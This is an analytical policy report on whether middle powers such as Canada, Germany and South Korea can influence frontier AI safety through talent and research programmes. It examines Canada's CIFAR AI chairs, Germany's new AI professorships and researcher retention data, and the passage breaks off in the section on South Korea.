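# Can middle powers shape frontier AI safety through talent and research policy?

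## Who the middle powers are and how they might gain influence

A middle power is a state with more influence than a small country but less than a great power. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually means an advanced economy, other than the United States or China, that has AI expertise or a place in the AI supply chain but does not lead in building the most capable models. Canada, the UK, Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands all fit. Governments in this group pay to attract researchers, run institutes that test AI models, and fund AI safety research, which aims to find, understand and reduce the harm that advanced AI could cause through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. But American and Chinese companies build the leading models, so it is unclear whether this spending affects how safely those models are built.

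Scholars have never agreed on what makes a middle power. The political scientist Richard Higgott (2026) traces the idea to the nineteenth century, when it described the countries that sat between Europe's great powers. During the Cold War, much of the literature defined middle powers by size, power, population and location. Higgott, with Andrew Cooper and Kim Nossal, instead defined them by conduct, as countries that worked through international institutions and built coalitions around particular problems. Higgott now thinks that this description always flattered these countries, and that the term has no definitive meaning. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Stuck in the Middle* notes that countries can also simply claim the title, as Australia and Canada have tried to do.

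Writers on AI avoid much of this by asking where a country stands in the industry, but they draw the line in different places. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, counts most advanced economies other than the US and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), does not require wealth. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no leading developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making affects how companies deploy their models. Its twenty include Kenya, Nigeria and Peru but not the Netherlands. That definition suits a study of legislation better than one of talent and hardware, because a country that hopes to affect AI development through talent or hardware needs either the money to pay researchers or a product that the industry cannot easily buy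 elsewhere. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for grant proposals, has a list closer to common usage: the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, plus blocs such as the European Union.

A few countries are borderline cases. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which train their own general-purpose models, though Schwab and colleagues judge both companies to be below the frontier based on estimated computing power. The UK is more unusual because Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company.

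### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. California's Senate Bill 53, of 2025, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold, on the grounds that the boundary moves with the technology. The moving boundary is probably better for judging a government's influence, because an institute that can test only two-year-old models may still be testing models above a fixed threshold, yet have little to offer frontier developers.

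At the end of 2026 those companies are mostly American. Artificial Analysis' 17 November ranking, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the same two models lead a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. Chinese developers are not far behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful.

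Middle powers also build AI models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korean government figures showing eight notable models from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. None of the eight matched the best American and Chinese systems, mainly because of limited computing power.

A model's final training run takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Developers also need chips for the experiments that help them decide what to train, and to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide margins of error. OpenAI split its 2025 total roughly evenly between research and serving users,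 and it has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how this advantage grows: more chips make stronger models, which bring in customers, whose money helps pay for the next generation.

A newcomer could rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but there are few companies to rent from. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI computing power in 2025, and that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one cluster Amazon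 built for Anthropic in Indiana.

The public money that middle powers have committed so far will not close this gap. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven very large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion that it hopes to raise from private investors. At the exchange rate Brookings uses, the whole programme is worth about $35 billion, less than OpenAI alone plans to spend on computing in one year. So a middle power that wants a say in frontier safety has to get it through the people, research, tests or hardware parts it can supply to the companies that have the chips.

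### From a budget to a developer's decision

Governments tend to announce talent and research policies in terms of money and posts. Such a policy affects a frontier model only if several things happen. The money has to create the post, and somebody has to fill it. That person has to stay in the country and work on AI safety rather than, say, medical imaging. The work then has to reach a frontier developer, and the developer has to act on it.

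The number of posts that end in a changed decision is therefore a product:

changed decisions = posts funded × share filled × share of those people who stay × share of those who work on safety × share of those whose work reaches a developer × share of that work the developer acts on

Each share applies only to what remains after the previous step. Suppose two governments run such programmes, with 100 posts in Programme A and 40 in Programme B. Every number in the table is invented.

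| Step | A: share surviving | A: number left | B: share surviving | B: number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts funded | | 100 | | 40 |
| Somebody fills the post | 90% | 90 | 75% | 30 |
| The person is still in the country five years later | 60% | 54 | 80% | 24 |
| The person works on AI safety | 1 in 3 | 18 | all | 24 |
| The work reaches a frontier developer | 1 in 3 | 6 | 1 in 2 | 12 |
| The developer acts on it | 1 in 6 | 1 | 1 in 4 | 3 |

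Programme A looks more successful than the much smaller Programme B if ministers report only the share of posts filled, which is 90% for A and 75% for B. Yet B changes three decisions, compared with one for A. Doubling any share doubles the result, but a share that is already 90% has almost no room to grow. Filling every post would have raised A's figure only to about 1.1, while doubling the share of its people who work on safety would have raised it to 2.

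The arithmetic assumes that researchers are interchangeable and that the steps are independent. But one person with the right idea may matter more than the other ninety-nine, and the people whose work developers most want are plausibly also the most likely to leave. A researcher who trains in Toronto and then joins a safety team in San Francisco drops out of the table at the third step, but may do more for the safety of frontier models there than at home. The chain measures what a country's government gets for its money, which can differ from the benefit to the world.

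### Adoption and leverage

The last step, where the developer acts, can come about in two quite different ways.

One is influence by adoption, in which a developer changes what it does because it chooses to use a middle power's findings, tools or people. The middle power needs no authority over the developer. For example, a company might take up a safety technique from a university abroad, or repair a weakness that an outside tester has found.

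The other is influence by leverage, where developers or their governments change course because a middle power can withhold something they need. A gas engineer who will not reconnect a café's supply until the owner mends the flue has leverage even if the owner is not persuaded that the repair is needed. Countries have leverage at a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that buyers cannot easily go elsewhere. Brookings lists the machines that print circuits onto chips, high-bandwidth memory, optics and wafers among the things American industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

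(Writers on middle powers also use "adoption" for how quickly a country takes up AI in its own economy, which is a separate matter.)

Talent and research policy mostly works when others choose to adopt what it produces. A state can pay a scientist to stay, but it cannot easily stop a company from hiring the scientist away, and it cannot withhold a paper that is already public. Governments can also evaluate models, which means testing them in a structured way for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their findings. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the sample placed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

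Leverage looks more reliable, but a country has to decide how to use it. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) recommends finding a chokepoint as a sound bet in almost any future. In the most dangerous futures, the chokepoint's purpose is to preserve the country's access to American models. A government that uses its bargaining power to secure that access may have little left with which to ask for safer models. Brookings advises against using chokepoint supplies to apply pressure at all, and supporters and sceptics disagree about how far middle powers should press.

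### Judging a programme

Evaluators of public programmes distinguish between outputs, outcomes and impact. Outputs are what a programme directly produces, here the posts it fills. Outcomes are the changes those posts were meant to bring about in the country, above all retention, the share of recruited or trained people still working there after a stated time. Impact here means a change in a frontier developer's conduct, such as running a new test, delaying a release or adding a safeguard. Outputs are easy to count because the funder knows whether each post is filled. Measuring retention takes years of follow-up, and measuring impact usually depends on what a company chooses to disclose about why it changed its conduct.

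Counting a programme's results, even where possible, is not enough to measure its effect, because some of them would have happened without it. In the invented example, 54 of Programme A's recruits were still in the country after five years. If 40 of them would have been there anyway, because they had family nearby or another offer from a local university, the programme added only 14. Its yield would then fall from one changed decision to about a quarter of one, if the later shares hold. Researchers cannot directly observe what would have happened without the programme, known as the counterfactual, so they estimate it from a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed the funding or similar scientists whom the scheme did not cover. A comparison group is much harder to find at the other end of the chain, where a developer that adopts a foreign test might have written a similar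 one itself within a few months.

Four questions follow for any programme that claims to give a middle power influence over frontier AI.

- Was the target met? This is usually the easiest to answer, and a missed target is informative, since an empty post influences nobody.
- Did anyone measure retention, over what period, and against what comparison? A figure for people hired says nothing about how many of them remain.
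- Did anyone outside the country change course? A good answer names the developer or government and what it did differently.
- Could somebody withdraw the influence? A developer can stop sharing its models with a foreign tester, and a customer can find a second supplier.

The last of these became real in June 2026. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, as Winter-Levy recounts, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Brookings, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

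## Canada's AI chairs: targets met while the elite share fell

In 2017, Canada became the first country to announce a national AI strategy, mainly to stop researchers from leaving. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton did much of the early work behind today's AI models, and American companies and universities had long recruited the researchers around them. *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that fear of a brain drain led technology executives and academics to lobby the federal government in early 2017 for money to train and keep AI researchers.

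The government responded in its March 2017 budget with C$125 million over five years for the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. It put the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) in charge, a non-profit that had started its first AI programme in 1983. In its evaluation of the first phase, the responsible federal department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2022), found that 93% of the money had gone to three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. CIFAR named the first 29 research chairs in 2018. In 2021 the government renewed the strategy to 2031 with another C$443.8 million, much of it for the commercial use of AI, which brought the total to C$568.8 million.

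### How a chair works and what it costs

A Canada CIFAR AI Chair gives a professor five years of research funding from CIFAR. The professor works at a Canadian university, belongs to one of the three institutes, and can use the money to hire graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The terms let the professor change topics midway, and interviewees in the government's evaluation gave moving quickly into AI safety as an example.

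*Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that CIFAR had C$162.2 million for this work in the current ten-year phase. It spent the last C$24 million in May 2026 on 42 professors, or about C$570,000 each, which is C$114,000 a year. The federal government pays much more to recruit established scientists from abroad. *Canada recruits dozens of foreign scientists, researchers, poaching many from U.S* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a separate scheme, open to all fields, that is spending C$504 million over eight years on 64 foreign recruits, some of them from Harvard and MIT. That is nearly C$1 million a year for each recruit, more than eight times the annual cost of a chair.

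So a chair probably does more to persuade a researcher who already likes living in Canada than to compete with a frontier developer on pay. Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR, says that Silicon Valley firms offer a lot of money, but some leading researchers still choose Canada for the quality of life and the network of colleagues.

### What the government's evaluators found

The fullest account of the programme's results is ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), which covers the second phase. Its cover is dated January 2025, but it includes results for the whole financial year ending 31 March 2025, so ISED must have finished it later, perhaps in January 2026. The figures on chairs stop earlier than the rest, at 2023-24.

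ISED's evaluators reviewed documents, literature and the programme's own data, drew on five surveys, held 38 interviews and wrote four case studies. The main evidence on the chairs is a survey that 72 of 120 chairs answered. The interviewees were six ISED managers, fourteen executives or board members of the funded organisations, fifteen chairs and scientific advisers, and three members of the strategy's programme committee. All of them ran the strategy, advised on it or received money from it. No group was made up of people who had turned down or given up a chair.

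| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 135 by March 2026 | 129 in 2023-24 |
| Graduates whom the chairs supervised | 160 by March 2026 | 310 in 2023-24 |
| Active research teams at the three institutes | 150 | 360 in 2023-24 |
| Peer-reviewed papers from the institutes | 550 | 1,164 to 1,402 a year |
| Canada's place among the G7 countries in the Tortoise AI index | 4th or better | 3rd |
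| Canada's place in Stanford's AI index | 2nd | 3rd |

Most of these results look like successes, and some surely are. But the institutes had 175 research teams in 2021-22, the first year of the new phase, against a target of 150. The chairs supervised 254 graduates in 2022-23, already more than 50% above ISED's target for 2026. Targets met this early were probably too low, so beating them is little evidence of what the second phase added. The one clear miss in the table is Canada's place in Stanford's index, which depends on how fast other countries move. ISED attributes the drop to slow adoption and commercialisation of AI by Canadian industry.

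The strategy set aside C$40 million for computers dedicated to AI research, and interviewees thought that access to such machines helps to attract talent. Most steps in the computing projects ran between one and nearly two years late, held up by procurement, scarce equipment and slow agreement on how to share the processors. The organisation responsible had planned to spend about C$619,000 in 2022-23 but spent nothing. Meanwhile, large language models had pushed up demand for computing, and in 2024 the government announced C$2 billion for AI computing. Interviewees described the original project as a stopgap.

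Of the 72 chairs who answered the survey, about 44 (61%) said they had considered a position abroad, and about 30 (42%) said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. Most of the others said the scope, quality or timing of their work would have suffered.

The 42% figure is the closest ISED comes to a counterfactual, and it deserves some weight because professors know what other grants they could have won. But the department that surveyed them also pays for their chairs, and it did so at a time when they had reason to want the programme renewed. The question was also about research projects. ISED does not report how many of the 44 would have taken a job abroad without a chair, which matters more for retention.

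### The elite count

ISED's evaluation credits the chairs with strengthening Canadian research. Under the same finding, it reports that Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019, second only to the United States, to 3% in 2022, when Canada ranked sixth.

These numbers come from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago that studies where authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, trained and now work. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) counts authors with accepted papers as top-tier, roughly the top 20% of the field. "Most elite" refers to a much smaller group, which Hemmadi identifies as the authors whose papers the conference selected for oral presentation.

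Hemmadi also reports MacroPolo's figures on where top researchers with Canadian graduate degrees work. In 2019, half were in Canada and a quarter were in the United States. By 2022, the share in Canada had fallen to 37.5% and the share in the United States had risen to 43.8%.

Because of how MacroPolo built the group, the figures are much weaker evidence than they seem that the strategy failed to stop a brain drain.

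The "most elite" group covered a wider slice of the field in 2022 than in 2019. ISED describes the 2019 group as the top 0.5%, while MacroPolo's update labels the category as roughly the top 2% in both years. Synced's *NeurIPS 2019 The Numbers* (2019) reports that the conference chose 36 of 6,743 submissions for oral presentation, or 0.5%. The NeurIPS (2022) fact sheet lists 184 main oral papers from 9,634 submissions, or 1.9%. ISED's label is therefore right for 2019 and MacroPolo's is right for 2022. Because the 2022 slice was about 3.6 times as wide, a country whose strength lay at the very top could lose share even if none of its researchers left.

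The 2019 group was also small. MacroPolo (2019) counted only 113 people with oral papers at the previous year's conference. If 2019 was similar, Canada's 10% was about eleven people, and a good year for two or three laboratories could account for all of them. At about three authors per paper, the 184 oral papers of 2022 would have had some 550 authors, and 3% of 550 is about 17 people. This rough estimate assumes that MacroPolo counted every oral author, but it suggests that the number of elite researchers working in Canada may have risen while Canada's share fell by more than two-thirds.

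When Hemmadi put the figures to her, Strome offered another explanation, that they mainly reflect China's rise. China's share of the elite group went from next to nothing in 2019 to 12% in 2022, perhaps partly because more Chinese researchers took part in the conference. If China's 12 points had come from all other countries in proportion to their 2019 shares, the American share would have fallen from 65% to 57%, which matches the actual drop. Canada's would have fallen only from 10% to about 9%. China's rise therefore accounts for the American decline but for very little of the Canadian one.

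The figures on who stayed are even weaker evidence. The smallest group that can produce both 37.5% and 43.8% is 16 people, with 6 in Canada and 7 in the United States, though groups of 32 or 48 would also fit. If the group was 16, two more people staying would have raised the Canadian figure to 50%, the same as in 2019. If those 16 are a sample of the top researchers Canada trains, the 95% confidence interval for the 37.5% is about 18% to 61%. The 2019 figures, a half and a quarter, could come from as few as four people.

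These are not ordinary retention rates either, because MacroPolo does not follow a class of graduates for a fixed number of years. The stay rates in its earlier article on where American-trained researchers end up, *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), average together recent graduates, mid-career researchers and veterans. A change in that mix would change the rate even if every graduating class behaved like the one before it.

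Canada's share of the work singled out at one leading conference fell between 2019 and 2022 by more than China's rise can explain. The wider definition and luck in 2019 probably each explain part of the drop. ISED says Canada kept adding researchers while other countries added them faster, which fits the numbers. MacroPolo's count does not show that more of Canada's best researchers were leaving, but it does not rule that out.

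### Where the graduates live

Tax returns provide better evidence about departures. Statistics Canada's *Retention of science, technology, engineering, mathematics and computer science graduates in Canada* (2025) links income tax files to the records of everyone who graduated in these fields from publicly funded Canadian institutions between 2010 and 2020. It counts graduates as still present in any year they file a Canadian return. The study covers tens of thousands of graduates a year, whereas MacroPolo may have had 16, and it measures presence at a stated time.

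| Still filing in Canada three years after graduating (classes of 2015 to 2018) | Canadian students | International students |
|---|---|---|
| All science, engineering, mathematics and computing degrees | 89% | 64% |
| Bachelor's | 89% | 56% |
| Master's | 90% | 72% |
| Doctorate | 83% | 54% |
| Computer and information science, all levels | 86% | 68% |

("Canadian students" includes permanent residents.)

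Most graduates stay. Among people who earned doctorates between 2010 and 2014, 80% of the Canadians and 46% of the international students were still filing after three years, and both rates have risen since. Kari Norman, an economist at the financial group Desjardins, called the overall result good news in *Canada isn’t losing as many STEM grads as you think* (Hemmadi, 2025).

In the same study, Canadian computer science graduates of universities ranked highly worldwide were less likely to still be filing after three years than those of other institutions, 77% against 90%. Doctoral graduates left more often than master's graduates, and nearly half of the international doctoral graduates had left within three years. Graham Dobbs of the Conference Board of Canada, a research organisation, told Hemmadi that Canada has a major problem if the best students are the ones leaving.

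This supports the suspicion that the people frontier developers most want are also the most likely to leave. Statistics Canada's 77% and MacroPolo's 37.5% are not really comparable, though they fit that pattern. The 77% covers Canadian computer science students at every degree level, while MacroPolo's group mixes nationalities and career stages.

The tax study's records also cannot separate emigrants from people who stay in Canada and file no return. The study has no category for AI and no separate figure for computer science doctorates. Its three-year rates end with the class of 2018, whose third year was 2021, so they are too early to show any change in where people went during the hiring rush that followed ChatGPT.

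### Why both records can be true

ISED found that Canada's AI chairs programme beat nearly all its targets, while Canada slipped down MacroPolo's ranking. Both findings can be correct because ISED and MacroPolo counted different things.

The graduate target counts degrees, so a chair's student who leaves Canada right after graduating adds as much to the total as one who stays for life. Suppose that all 310 graduates of 2023-24 had earned doctorates, that half were international students, and that they left at the rates Statistics Canada found. The first two assumptions are invented for illustration. After three years, about 213 would be in Canada and 97 would not, but ISED would still have recorded 310 graduates.

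For the 2022 evaluation, ISED planned to survey the students and junior researchers who had taken part in CIFAR's activities, but it dropped the idea because it had contact details only for members of a separate fellowship scheme. For the second evaluation, it surveyed chairs and companies but no graduates. Yet the government already has the means to track graduates, because Statistics Canada has the student records and tax files, and the institutes presumably know who their students were.

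The chair survey has a different fault because it reached only sitting chairs. It asked them whether they had ever thought of going abroad, but their answers cannot show how many chairs had left. The total number of chairs does not show this either, because a university can fill an empty chair with somebody new and the count stays the same.

Two published totals give a rough idea of turnover. According to the government's 2026 strategy, the programme has funded over 150 researchers since it began, and 143 people held chairs in May 2026. Very few have ever given up a chair if the first figure includes the newest appointments, but perhaps one in five has if it doesn't. Neither estimate shows how many of them left Canada, since a professor can retire or lose a chair and stay in the country.

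Most importantly, there is no comparison group. ISED's evaluators acknowledge that it was difficult to separate the strategy's effect from that of other federal programmes, and they dealt with this by asking the people involved. Researchers have built comparison groups for Denmark's tax break for foreign scientists and for China's Young Thousand Talents scheme. The share of Canada's chairs who would have stayed anyway could be 20% or 80%, and no published figure narrows that range.

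### 2026: a lapse, a rescue and an expansion

In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes wrote to the government that the money for new chairs was about to run out. The Canadian Press obtained the letter through an access-to-information request and published its contents in January 2026. The institutes warned that Canada would be unable to recruit AI researchers through the programme after 31 March 2026, and that the damage would start well before then because academics look for jobs nine to twelve months ahead. They asked for C$186 million to extend the chairs, as part of a C$434 million package, but the autumn budget did not include it.

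In the letter, which is also the best source on departures, the institutes said chairs had left in earlier years for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. The Canadian Press gives no names, numbers or dates. Of the three, only xAI builds frontier models, so a chair who went there may still have some influence over one.

The letter reported 126 chairs, three fewer than in 2023-24, with the target date less than a year away. CIFAR announced its last batch on 21 May 2026. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists 22 new appointments and 20 renewals, which brought the total to 143. If the renewed professors were already in the count, there were about 121 chairs beforehand, so CIFAR missed its target of 135 on the due date, 31 March, and passed it seven weeks later. Strome told Hemmadi that every chair had funding until at least March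 2027 and that there would be no gap if the government extended the programme in time.

In June, the government promised nearly 200 chairs in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy: AI for All* (2026). The strategy gives the starting point as 130, but University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* puts the current total at 143. The promised increase is about 70 chairs from the first figure and under 60 from the second.

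The new strategy also promises skilled AI workers faster entry and easier permanent residency, so that Canada keeps those it recruits. These measures target a real weakness, since many international doctoral graduates leave. But they seem inconsistent with other federal policy. Hemmadi reported in 2025 that the government was capping the number of international students and narrowing their path to permanent residence.

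The strategy has no measure of whether any of this works. Its intended outcomes include up to 250,000 new jobs, a supercomputer, and 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, but none concerns how many researchers stay. The next evaluation could easily find, once again, that the posts are full without measuring whether researchers stay in them.

### How many chairs work on safety

Neither ISED's evaluation nor CIFAR's announcement gives the number of chairs who work on AI safety. CIFAR lists safe and trustworthy AI alongside healthcare, biotechnology and sustainable energy. When the evaluators asked chairs how others had applied their research, the options included health care, environmental uses and security (chosen by 9%), but not the safety of AI models. ISED's glossary defines AI safety as practices that make AI beneficial and minimise harm, which almost any careful researcher could claim to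 follow.

The May renewals include David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, whom Hemmadi describes as working on AI safety, and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia. Clune recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that hopes to build self-improving AI and that investors valued at US$4 billion in its first funding round. Each man counts as one chair towards the 143.

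The programme's recent growth has mostly been in other directions. Three-quarters of the May positions belong to Amii, whose chief executive, Cam Linke, has said that it is recruiting people from outside computer science who can bring AI into their own fields. One of the new chairs is a biologist. The government's new strategy cites three researchers as examples of the institutes' work. One built a note-taking tool for emergency doctors, another uses machine learning to find cancer in ultrasound scans, and the third helped build a fact-checking assistant for journalists. This work gives Canada no obvious influence over how frontier developers build their models, though it may all be a good use of public money. A separate research programme, which CIFAR runs for Canada's AI safety institute, is aimed more directly at such influence.

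The most promising case for the chairs is Bengio, who holds one. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that started inside Mila and is designing AI systems meant to oversee the autonomous agents that frontier developers release. If a developer adopted one, Canada could fairly claim influence by adoption. But Bengio was eminent and in Montreal before the strategy existed, and he might well have founded LawZero without a chair. The government's strategy presents LawZero as proof that Canada is at the centre of global safety work, but does not name a developer that uses anything LawZero has made.

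## Germany, South Korea and Singapore: programmes judged by headcount

In November 2018, Germany promised at least 100 additional AI professorships. South Korea has set targets for the number of people it trains in digital skills, and Singapore wants 15,000 AI practitioners. Officials can count all of these within a few years, but, as with Canada's chairs and their graduates, the German and Korean totals do not necessarily fall when someone leaves. Singapore's goal refers to people currently working, so its total falls when someone leaves and recovers only when an employer finds a replacement, who may well come from abroad.

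### Germany's hundred professorships

The German government set itself a 2025 deadline for new AI professorships. It could not create the posts itself, because universities and the sixteen states set up professorships and choose their subjects. Instead, it paid for posts through several programmes and counted the AI professorships that resulted.

In September 2020 Germany's research minister told a parliamentary commission that universities had filled 28 of the 100 additional AI professorships. Members of parliament from the far-right AfD asked where the 28 had come from. The government's written answer of November 2020, *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*, confirmed that 15 belonged to a tenure-track programme, which pays for junior professorships that can become permanent. The federal and state governments had launched that programme in 2016, two years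 before the AI strategy, to fund 1,000 posts. The questioners also complained that the other 13 had only a loose connection with AI, citing a chair in civil law, technology law and IT law. The government answered that its strategy covered existing programmes as well as new ones, and that leaving out the established ones would distort the picture.

The tenure-track posts were new professorships, so calling them "relabelled" is a little unfair. But the governments had agreed to pay for them before Berlin made its promise. The strategy's effect depends on how many of these posts would otherwise have gone to other subjects, and universities had many reasons of their own to hire in AI. The government's answer includes no estimate of that number.

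Germany made its hundredth appointment in May 2022, three years early, and the total reached 150 by 2023. The OECD, which reviewed the country's AI policy, gives a breakdown of the appointments.

| Programme | Professorships by 2023 |
|---|---|
| Tenure-track programme of 2016 | 85 |
| Five AI centres at universities | 24 |
| Humboldt professorships for AI, for researchers working abroad | 18 |
| Joint posts of universities and research institutes | 15 |
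| Programmes of the German Research Foundation | 8 |

Without the tenure-track posts, the total would be 65. The centres and the Humboldt professorships, which the government designed specifically for AI, produced 42. On either stricter count, Germany would still have been well short of 100 in 2023.

The baseline for the additional professorships is also unclear. *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2020), by the digital industry association Bitkom, put the existing number of AI professors at 200 or more, and Bavaria was planning another 100 of its own. A ministry-funded study for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-backed AI network, had warned in 2019 that neither the definition of AI nor the number of existing AI professors was clear. In a 2020 reply to parliament, quoted in *Deutschland als KI-Standort* (Maham, Heumann and colleagues, 2022), the government said it had no exact statistics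 on AI researchers because people did not use a consistent definition. Without a starting count, nobody can work out the net increase. If an AI professor retired and the university gave the post to a chemist, the official total would not fall.

Eighteen of the professors should have come from abroad, since the Humboldt professorship for AI exists to recruit people who work in other countries. The government had planned 30 of these professorships by 2024. Hiring this way is slow because a researcher first wins the award and then negotiates terms with the university that made the nomination, so the Humboldt Foundation's *Jahresbericht 2021* lists awards and acceptances separately. The foundation made nine AI awards that year. Its *New Alexander von Humboldt Professors selected* (2022) reports that six of the ten winners in November 2022 worked in AI, and that the ten came from universities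 in the United States, the Netherlands and the UK. Recruiting from Amsterdam or London benefits Germany, but only moves expertise from one middle power to another.

The OECD does not report where the other 132 professors came from. The nearest figure is from the Bavarian state government, which reported that about a quarter of the first chairs filled under its technology programme, in several technical fields, went to people who had been working abroad. If the same share held for the 132, about 50 of Germany's 150 new AI professors would have come from abroad, but this is only a guess.

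A federal audit of the professorships is hard to find. The government arranged an independent evaluation of a different programme, on AI in university teaching, and expected results in late 2025. When members of parliament asked in August 2024 what targets had replaced the goal of 100 professorships, the government pointed to the 150 professorships and the programmes behind them (Bundesregierung, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung*, 2024).

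Outside experts were less satisfied. Participants in a February 2024 discussion summarised by Forschungsgipfel (2024), a German research-policy forum, complained that Germany had many AI professorships but few AI centres, and that the federal strategy named no milestones or budgets. Forschungsgipfel also lists the loss of talent among the main themes of another session that month, moderated by Uwe Cantner, who chairs the government's Expert Commission on Research and Innovation. These were the panellists' opinions, not findings of Cantner's commission.

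The OECD described the 150 professorships as a success, and the people it consulted wanted the effort to continue. Its chapter on talent does not say how many of the professors are still in post or how many work on safety. Some German research is directly connected to a frontier developer. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics and Google, for instance, have run a joint centre in Saarbrücken since 2022, but it studies visual computing, interaction and AI in general.

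### Where Germany's AI doctorates go

Maham and colleagues, at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, gathered the most detailed evidence on who stays in Germany. They identified 111 people working there in August 2022 who had published at least twelve times across 13 AI conferences since 2012. Ninety of them supervised doctoral students. The team collected the names of 1,557 of these students from current university web pages and archived copies from 2015 and 2018, and found matching LinkedIn profiles for 58% of them.

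Of these, 396 had finished their doctorates and listed a current employer. On average they had graduated three years earlier.

| Where they worked in 2022 | Share |
|---|---|
| Germany, all graduates | 63% |
| Germany, if their first degree was German | 69% |
| Germany, if their first degree was foreign | 54% |
| United States, all graduates | 13% |
| Switzerland, all graduates | 7% |
| UK, all graduates | 5% |

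Maham and colleagues compare the 54% with an American study's finding that 82% of foreign doctoral graduates in AI-related fields were still in the United States after five years. They hypothesise that Germany is a kind of middle power in the talent market, drawing students from Asia and Eastern Europe and then losing many of the best to the leading AI countries. This seems a fair reading of the numbers.

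About 80% of those who went to the United States, Switzerland or the UK worked for companies. The biggest employers in the United States were Meta, Amazon, Apple and Google, and Google DeepMind was among the main ones in Britain. Some of these graduates therefore joined companies that develop frontier models, though the study does not cover what they worked on. Even among those who stayed in Germany, the most common employer was an American company, Amazon, just ahead of Bosch and the Technical University of Munich.

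The 63% probably overstates the share of graduates Germany keeps. The sample starts from professors who were still in Germany in 2022, so it omits students whose professors had already moved away, and some of those students may have moved too. Maham and colleagues also expect more of the graduates to leave over time.

The figure is also weak evidence about the effect of the new professorships. Someone who graduated three years before the survey did so in about 2019, when universities had filled hardly any of them. A second round of the study could use the same method to follow students of the 150 new professors, which would come much closer to an evaluation.

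### South Korea trains more people and loses some every year

South Korea's targets are larger and looser. In August 2022 the education ministry announced a plan to train a million digital workers by 2026. "Digital worker" is a much wider category than "AI researcher". Lim reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT and Ministry of National Defense to Train* that the armed forces would teach 50,000 people digital skills during military service by 2026, for use in industry after their discharge, and would also train 1,000 military specialists in science and technology. Published results against these targets are hard to find, although the deadline has nearly arrived.

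*AI 실무인재 양성을 위한 국내 교육체계 분석 및 시사점* (진 and 윤, 2026), a review of Korean AI education from primary school upwards, describes universities as now having to produce both practical AI workers and the few people who can develop core technology. The national AI strategy committee's current plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), covers 2026 to 2028. It aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and securing core AI talent is one of its twelve areas.

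Korea has better evidence than Germany on departures across the whole AI workforce. The Bank of Korea's *Labor Market and Job Mobility of AI Professionals* (Park Geunyong, Seo Donghyun, Oh Samil and Han Jinsu, December 2025) uses LinkedIn profiles compiled by the data company Revelio Labs. The data cover about 1.1 million people who had worked in Korea since 2010 and more than 10 million job records. The four economists counted people as AI workers if their profiles listed at least one AI skill from a set the economists had chosen.

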